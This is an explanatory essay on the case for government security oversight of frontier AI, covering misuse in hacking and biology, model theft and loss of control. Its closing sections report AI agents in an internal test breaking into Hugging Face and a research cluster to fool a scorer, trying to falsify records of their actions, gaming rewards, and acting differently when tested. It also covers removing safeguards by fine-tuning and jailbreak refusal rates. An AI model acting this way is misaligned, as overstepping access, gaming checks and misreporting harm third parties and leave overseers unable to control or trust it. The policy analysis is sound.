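# Catastrophic misuse, loss of control and stolen models as arguments for government security oversight of frontier AI

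## The risks, the possible culprits and what security oversight means

Security oversight of frontier AI is government rules, inspection or assistance meant to stop people from stealing, sabotaging or misusing the most capable AI systems, and to keep those systems under human control. Its advocates think a failure at one company could do catastrophic harm to people who have never dealt with that company. They disagree about how the catastrophe would begin. Some have terrorists or criminals in mind, and others a foreign intelligence service, the AI system itself or the people who run the company. The oversight they ask for depends a good deal on which of these threats they have in mind.

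### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, like those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that *could* have capabilities that severely threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after the public has used it for a while.

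A frontier AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units that pass signals from one layer to the next. The model weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts them slightly each time the model gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys ends up in the weights.

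The weights are also files. Someone who copies them needs software to run them and, for a large model, specialised chips, which cloud companies rent out. They do not need the training data, the research staff or the training budget. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that because running a trained model costs far less than training one, many more people could afford to misuse a frontier model than to make one. In 2024 RAND, the American research institute that devised the usual scale for grading how well weights are protected, called the weights an AI organisation's "crown jewels".

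A copy also frees its holder from the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some of these run on the developer's servers, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and checks on who holds an account. They no longer apply when someone runs the weights on other machines. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The holder of a copy can undo this with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of the desired behaviour. Fine-tuning can be cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 turning Meta's language model LLaMA into a rough imitation of ChatGPT.

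Developers have had partial success in making refusals survive this treatment. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can make a model ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned two of its own smaller models as an attacker would, and reported that they still fell short of its threshold for high capability. That is reassuring about those two models, but it is little evidence about the risk from a model that already has dangerous capabilities and is restrained only by its refusals.

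Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once weights are released this way or leaked, the developer can never recall the copies. Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within a week people had posted them on several websites.

### Who might cause the harm

Malicious use means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. In the simplest case, outside users open an ordinary account and try to get around the model's safeguards with their prompts. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This can happen even if nobody intends harm.

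Theft here means the unauthorised copying of model weights or of the research secrets that a rival would need to reproduce a model. RAND (2026) has extended its work on weights to cover these secrets. Sabotage is secret tampering with a model, its training data or its infrastructure to degrade the model or change its behaviour. Theft kills no one directly, but it puts the model in the hands of people who may then misuse it or lose control of it, so an argument from theft always depends partly on the argument from misuse or the argument from loss of control.

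The remaining possible culprits are the developer's own leaders and staff. They already have access to the model, and the safeguards on public use may not apply to them. They may also do a great deal with a model during internal deployment, when the company uses it before or instead of releasing it publicly. They might cut corners or do something worse, such as an executive using the model for private ends. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) stressed corner-cutting in *Defense in Depth*, an action plan that the US State Department commissioned. They said competition pushes companies to build capabilities at the expense of safety and security.

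The table gives one example for each source of catastrophe. Only the third example actually happened, and WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* mentioned it in March 2024.

| Where the harm starts | Example |
|---|---|
| Outside users | A person with no scientific training gets a model's help to make a biological weapon |
| The AI system itself | A model deceives the people who supervise it and escapes their control |
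| Thieves and saboteurs | US prosecutors charged a Chinese national with seeking to steal AI secrets for two Chinese companies |
| The developer's leaders or staff | Executives skimp on testing and security to keep up with a rival |

In practice the rows overlap. An employee may steal a model, and a company in a hurry may leave its models poorly protected. Harris and colleagues based their argument on such a chain, in which competition leads to poor security, poor security to theft, and theft to a weapon aimed at the United States.

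Still, the remedy an official favours depends partly on the suspected culprit. An official who worries about thieves will see the company as a victim and want guards, secure data centres and warnings from the intelligence services. One who distrusts the company's executives will want oversight of developers' conduct, the part of security oversight that checks a company's own decisions through audits, disclosure, testing and protection of whistleblowers. Concern about outside users is a reason to test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold before it is released to the public. Concern about the AI system itself is a reason to start oversight earlier, during training and internal deployment, because a model that its developers cannot control is a problem even if nobody outside the company has access.

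### External costs, and three ways for a government to act

The usual argument for government involvement is that a company's decisions can harm people outside the company, even though it has its own reasons to avoid disaster. Anderljung and colleagues were referring to such harm when they wrote of the "negative externalities" that innovation can impose on society.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a security upgrade costs a developer $300 million and lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion in damage. The upgrade is worth $200 million to the developer (a tenth of $2 billion), so a firm that counts only its own losses will not buy it, even if the firm is neither malicious nor careless. For society as a whole, the upgrade is worth $2.2 billion (a tenth of $22 billion), more than seven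 times its price.

Lawsuits can make a firm pay for some of the harm it causes, which is one reason Harris and colleagues wanted a regime of criminal and civil liability. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that amount does not make it more careful. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, thought that liability for catastrophic AI risks might bankrupt even the biggest companies. The external-cost argument gives a reason to expect too little protection from companies left to themselves, but it does not show whether a government would do better.

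A government that wants to act has three broad options, which it can combine. One is to impose mandatory rules, with penalties for breaking them. These range from a duty on a company to report its activities to a licence that it must obtain before it releases a model or even trains one. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence for release with the approval that a new drug needs. They also saw a case for licensing development, because thieves can take a model before its release, and a licence could make protection against theft a condition of building the model.

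The government can also settle for voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu's summary of the terms includes "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies may accept such terms faster than a legislature can pass a law, but a firm that dislikes them can decline to sign, and that firm may be the one that most needs watching.

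Government assistance gives a company something it lacks, such as the classified intelligence about threats that Bengio and colleagues mention. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs American defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. Assistance helps most against thieves and saboteurs, because the company and the government both want to stop them, but it does little when the risk comes from the company itself.

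### How AI risk became a national security matter

The documents of 2023 and 2024 concern much weaker models than today's, and the main legal measure of the period is no longer in force. But people still use the framing those documents established when they argue about oversight.

Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, published their white paper in July 2023. They spoke mostly of "public safety" and based their case on three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model once it is available, and models spread through open release, imitation or theft to criminals and hostile governments whom no regulator can reach. They concluded that self-regulation would not be enough and asked for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what companies are doing, and enforcement.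 They were cautious about timing because the models of the day did not yet seem to have the capabilities they feared, and they warned that premature or badly aimed rules could become hard to change and burden safety research.

President Biden brought the language of national security into American AI policy on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). Its key term was the "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control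 through deception. The definition therefore covered both malicious use and loss of control. A model with safeguards still met the definition, which makes sense if one expects somebody to remove them.

The order drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a statute concerned with supplies for national defence. The Secretary of Commerce was to require developers of these models to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. Until officials settled on a more precise test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Reporting was mandatory, but the reporting clause set no standard for how well a company had to protect its weights.

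The action plan by Harris and colleagues at the company Gladstone AI followed in February 2024 and went much further. VentureBeat reported that they had begun work in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and had spoken with more than 200 people in governments and companies. The State Department paid for the work but did not adopt its views. Harris and colleagues named two catastrophic risks, weaponisation and loss of control, compared them to weapons of mass destruction, and argued that the spread of AI capabilities made both worse. They proposed temporary safeguards and export controls first, then a new federal agency with the power to license AI development, and finally an international agency to verify compliance. Their evidence shows what well-placed people feared in 2023 but not how likely those events were, and they called the degree and timing of the risk highly uncertain.

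The field was changing quickly. The paper gave the example of rules under which an outsider starting from scratch would need 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. No such rules came into force, and eleven months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that performed comparably to o1, a newer and stronger OpenAI model, on a number of benchmarks.

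In December 2024, Zelikow and colleagues, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and RAND president Jason Matheny, wrote that they thought "AI safety" had come to mean checking companies' products. They wanted governments to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the best models, including models that hostile states built for themselves. Loss of control was the second threat on their list. They took no position on how soon AI might match the full range of human abilities, so a reader could accept their agenda without accepting any forecast.

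President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The next month Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that too much restriction would paralyse a promising technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still included security measures, such as high-security data centres. It also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models by agreement with developers, the lead in checking frontier models for abilities relevant to national security, according to IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*. That November, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the government still had a duty to protect national security, despite the enthusiasm for innovation.

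The argument regained prominence in June 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos became able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. A new executive order set up voluntary government access to such models before release and expressly ruled out using its provisions to create a licensing scheme. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from "safety", meaning making AI systems act on human values, to "security", meaning protecting them from outside attack. The choice of which models to cover fits that reading. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) bases the threshold on a model's cyber capabilities alone. It leaves out evasion of human control, which Biden's drafters had listed beside weapons and hacking.

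## The argument from malicious use

A threshold based on hacking ability makes sense if the main worry is what people will do with a model. That worry leads to an argument for oversight in five steps:

1. A frontier model gives many people a dangerous ability that few had before.
2. A few of those people would use it to do serious harm.
3. The harm would fall mostly on third parties, people who are neither the developer nor its customers.
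4. The developer therefore spends too little on preventing it.
5. The state holds knowledge of weapons and threats that companies lack.

If all five steps hold, a government has a case for having a say in who may use the model and with what safeguards. Someone could accept the first two steps but not the conclusion, perhaps because they think developers already have enough reason to be careful.

The first two steps work by multiplication. Suppose that a model lets ten million people do something that used to take rare expertise, that one in a million of them wants to use it for mass harm, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Ten people then try, and on average one succeeds. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows how AI could make attacks more common without making anyone more malicious. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects roughly this pattern. According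 to its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The best evidence for step 1, that models give people dangerous abilities, comes from hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws came from its general programming skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers did not know about, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the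 flaw. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

Anthropic expected other developers, including some less committed to safety, to reach the same point soon, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October it moved to three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

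Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, are stronger evidence of a model's capabilities than its developer's own claims. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in expert-level puzzles, where a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete any of these puzzles before April 2025. AISI also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access to the network.

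Sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. One of their arguments, reported by the research group Epoch AI, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a good reply to anyone who expected disaster within weeks, but a weaker one to anyone who expects attacks to grow gradually. It also does not show what people would have done with GPT-5.5 if its safeguards had been removed.

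### The Zero Energy test

AISI then built harder simulated networks, which it calls ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. Even so, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

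| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. Each attempt cost $168, a price that would deter almost no one.

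Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a full account of the test's conditions, which limit what can be concluded from it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automated controls but no security team watching it, so nobody knows whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a foothold. AISI still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test does not show how much harder a test the models could have passed.

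OpenAI gives both Astra models its highest cyber rating, "Critical", and AISI thinks the results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reached a more mixed verdict, judging that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but finding no successful attacks on *fully* hardened targets. The model scored 52% for evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The two assessments are compatible if "hardened" includes a well-designed network that nobody is monitoring. The ability to attack such networks may be enough for the misuse argument, since many organisations have nobody monitoring theirs at night.

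### Who uses AI to attack

Step 2, that some people would use the ability, lacked good evidence until autumn 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as late as September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the FBI had warned of criminals and state-sponsored groups using the same AI hacking tool, which reportedly played a part in a break-in at the European Commission.

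So people are using AI to attack others, but the details make these attacks a weak basis for controlling frontier models. The attackers ran software built for legitimate security testing, using either cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this may change. None of them was a catastrophe. They support step 2 for ordinary crime and espionage, but don't show how many people would use a far more capable model for something worse.

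### Biological weapons

A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and Biden's drafters listed it as their first example. The evidence that AI helps people carry one out is more limited and harder to interpret than the evidence for cyberattacks, because a person can know what to do in a laboratory and still be unable to do it.

Models do very well on biology questions that don't require lab work. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, noted that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval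 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

The evidence from laboratory work is different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference that was far from statistically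 significant (P = 0.759).

Those percentages come to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few finishers, the trial would more likely than not have missed even a doubling of the success rate, so it is decent evidence against a dramatic effect but not against a moderate one. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports a positive trend, with the AI group doing better on 16 of 17 comparisons. The models in the trial are also more than a year old.

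Novices may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There are far fewer of these users, but each needs less help. A trial that finds no effect on beginners therefore does not show whether AI has increased the number of people who could do serious harm.

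A smaller comparison from November 2026 raises a different problem, the choice of baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether Beam, a model then awaiting launch, helped novices more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did with planning work on one dangerous virus. The test involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Beam's developer wanted to know how much one more model would add to the danger, which is a reasonable question before a launch. But if every developer compares its model with the most helpful one already available, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total grows. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) builds a similar baseline into its definition of "material uplift", which counts only what a model adds to other publicly available research and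 tools, so a dangerous model gives no uplift if an equally dangerous one is already public.

Developers have tended to take precautions against dangers they cannot rule out. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company limited Claude Mythos 5.1, which it credits with gains in biology as well as cybersecurity, to a small set of vetted organisations. These precautions are sensible if the worst case is a pandemic, but they are much weaker evidence for step 1 than the Zero Energy result, where somebody gave the model a hard task and it succeeded.

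### Who pays for the harm, and who understands it

Step 3 needs little defence. When criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, and most of them have never bought anything from the model's developer. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, but says the figure is hard to estimate.

It is less clear whether developers spend too little as a result. The argument from external costs implies that they do, yet Anthropic held back its best model and paid for other people's security work. This counts for a little less because usage credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and the partners were likely to become paying customers once the credits ran out. Still, Glasswing is a counterexample to the crude version of step 4, which holds that a company does nothing for outsiders unless forced.

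The case for step 4 is stronger across the industry than for any one firm. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which meets its duty under Californian law with a "barebones" document that describes its precautions only in general terms. Competitors subject to the same law typically publish much more. The lack of detail prevents outsiders from judging xAI's precautions, though it does not prove that they are weak.

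As for step 5, the NCSC receives reports of attacks from many sectors, whereas a developer sees mainly what happens on its own service. The gap is probably wider in biology, since much of what governments know about past weapons programmes is secret, and a company may be unable to tell whether a model's answer supplies what an attacker lacks. But governments have been slow to learn what the models can do. AISI's chief executive said he had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". According to Bullock, American officials had apparently been caught by surprise when they acted against another Anthropic model in June. Since companies know more about the models and governments know more about the attackers, they have good reason to share information and test models together. To justify compulsion, an advocate of oversight also needs step 4, because a developer that already wanted to spend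 the right amount on prevention would welcome the state's help without being ordered to take it.

### Rules on the model, on its release, or on laboratories and targets

Suppose that all five steps are sound. They still leave open where a government should intervene.

Concerns about malicious use give little support to controls on training. They are about what the public might do with a model, and the public cannot use a model that only its developer can access. The main exception is that thieves might copy the model and run it without safeguards, but that is a separate argument about theft.

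Rules on release fit this argument much better. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April 2026 commentary in the American law and policy journal *Just Security*, proposes that regulators should be able to test a model before its developer makes it broadly available, and to pause the release if the risk is unacceptable, without interfering with training. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can give a bank's security team more access than an anonymous customer, and can later withdraw access from either. An open-weight model can only be released to everyone or withheld. A rule about future releases therefore cannot recall the open models that the NCSC found attackers are using now, and could only affect what they will be using in a year or two.

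The laboratory trial suggests looking beyond the model, to controls on dangerous materials and on access to laboratories. If about 94% of novices failed with or without AI, then lack of practical skill stopped most of them, and these controls would take advantage of that barrier. They also work against attackers who don't use chatbots. It is uncertain how long the barrier will last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents already outperform the median expert on some laboratory-automation tasks, and people who can hand the work to machines need less skill.

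The equivalent for cyberattack is to protect the targets, and the NCSC's evidence strongly supports doing so. But millions of organisations run vulnerable software, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government can inspect the developers far more easily than it can get every hospital to install its updates. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, also argues that AI will favour attackers in the short term, because defenders cannot yet trust automated systems to act on their own. Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to catch up. Glasswing applied this reasoning, and the 10,000 flaws it found suggest that the delay was worthwhile. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that can reach most users within weeks, so a short delay would achieve less there. The misuse argument therefore supports staged release most clearly for hacking, and for biology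 it supports controls on materials and laboratories at least as strongly as controls on models.

### Restrictions that companies already impose

One might object that developers already do all this without being required to. Anthropic checks who its security users are. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security professionals and trains its models to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can also tighten its safeguards overnight, much faster than a legislature can act.

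These measures reduce misuse, but 91.5% offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. In practice attempts are not independent, and repeated failures may get an account flagged or closed. But a determined group can open more accounts, so the measures slow attackers down but may not stop them.

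The main reply to the objection is that the restrictions are voluntary. Just Security observed that in April no regulator or government could have forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks but does not say by how much. California and New York have passed laws that require disclosure but give no official the power to halt a release. Testing under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary.

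The claim about stopping a release soon proved too strong, at least for the United States. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos that Anthropic had opened to the public. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. The government acted through a law not written with AI models in mind and gave the company no due process. Bullock takes this as a reason for Congress to write proper rules. A defender of voluntary restraint might take it as a warning about what officials do with such powers. The episode supports both readings, but it also shows that declining to legislate had not prevented the government from intervening.

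Developers also differ in how much restraint they show, which is a more serious problem for the objection. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but OpenAI launched a model that scored about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Whether or not OpenAI was right to launch it, one company's caution gives defenders time only until a less cautious rival releases a comparable model. A binding minimum standard would apply to every developer within the regulator's reach, but not to a developer abroad that published its weights.

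## The argument from loss of control and misaligned superintelligence

A standard for releases would not have covered the model behind the best-known AI incident of 2026, because OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during an internal test in July, AI agents (models that use software on their own to work through tasks with many steps) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No criminal or spy was involved, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack an outside company.

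The argument from loss of control begins with the possibility that training may give a model goals that nobody intended, a fault researchers call misalignment. A sufficiently capable model could pursue those goals even while people tried to correct it or switch it off. The damage would spread beyond the company and across borders, so the state has a security interest in how companies train and run such models. Many who make this argument have in mind superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at everything. But researchers can test some of the argument's premises on today's models, and a good deal of evidence emerged in 2026.

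### Scores, goals and supervision

Paul Christiano prominently made this argument in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals of some kind and "call the shots" on Earth. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports him as saying that even a president who wanted to stop them would have no more chance than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

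His explanation begins with how companies train models using ratings, which reward answers that people like even when those answers aren't true or useful. A model that earns higher and higher ratings may be learning to help or learning to look helpful, and its developers can't tell which from the ratings alone. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI gives an old example of a program playing a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

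None of this requires a model to hate people. A system that pursues a high score has a reason to avoid correction, because after correction it may no longer get the score. This step is less secure than the one before it. A goal may lapse when the task ends, and a model that cheats on a test may have no plans for the day after. (Someone could also plant a goal in a model deliberately, but that is a form of sabotage.)

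Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, compared a human overseeing a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and said that nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. Developers have an advantage that the child lacks, because they build the model and can copy it, test it thousands of times and often read its working. However, Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano said in his lectures that models can notice a test and already adjust their behaviour to what the tester seems to be looking for.

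Christiano also estimates the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that unless development slows, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. These figures are compatible if he thinks such a system would probably not take over within that year. They are one person's judgement about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record. But even a government that thought his 10% was ten times too high would still be estimating a 1% chance of losing the power to govern within a year.

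### What "loss of control" covers

People use the phrase "loss of control" for very different events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, reviews 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments and draws 12 concrete scenarios from them. It compares the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. From this comparison, it distinguishes three degrees of loss of control.

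| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the level at which US agencies speak of a national event |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, ending in human extinction |

The takeover Christiano describes does not fit this scale well, because if AI systems ruled permanently but left people alive, nobody could contain the event, but humanity would not be extinct. The scale works better at the lower end, where it separates an agent that deletes the wrong files from a threat to the nation. Apollo Research warns that officials who confuse the two may overreact to small failures and prepare too little for large ones.

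The playbook also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system already has the abilities, resources and permissions to cause a disaster and only a trigger is missing. Society could reach this state without any AI system escaping, because companies and armies have good commercial and strategic reasons to hand over more work to AI. A long run without disasters would then be poor evidence of safety.

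### Danger before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued in January 2025 that a company can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. It contrasted frontier AI with cars and medical devices, which companies test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. Thieves may steal a model, employees may misuse it, or it may act on goals that nobody intended. In the last case, METR feared that an agent might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside machines or win over human supporters. Testing just before release comes too late to address these risks. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest, monitor that use, disclose their policies and protect whistleblowers.

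Internal deployment matters more now than it did then. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of their internal agents, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A campaign newsletter, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, reports the finding that these agents often have permissions comparable to those of human employees. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions. In August Anthropic disclosed a model that it had no plans to sell, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

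The comparison with employees explains why some authors treat an AI system as an insider threat, the term security staff use for someone who abuses legitimate access. Passwords and locked doors are meant to keep strangers out, but an agent that writes the company's code already has access. Some defences against disloyal employees also apply to AI agents. A company can give each agent only the access its task requires, have someone else approve risky actions, and keep logs that the agent cannot alter. But employers also rely on references and the fear of prison, which mean little for software, and an AI agent, unlike an employee, could enlist many copies of itself.

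An agent is easier to watch in one respect, because developers can often read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this may not last. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told US senators in September 2026 that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that humans could not fully understand (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

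Humans may also do less of the supervising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who spoke at the same hearing, estimated about a 50% chance that companies will have automated all AI research by the end of 2028. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the humans in such a company to a board of directors that has an all-AI workforce and depends on AI-written explanations of what is going on. AI systems that pose an insider threat would be much harder to handle if they also wrote the security reports.

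### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in began with a test of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet. Liu reports testimony from METR's president, Chris Painter, that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack. They obtained credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

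The agents did all this for a test score. Investigators from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But the agents had read about the test and wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the scorer, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Agents also repeatedly tried to falsify records of their actions, mostly without success. In three to six cases an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

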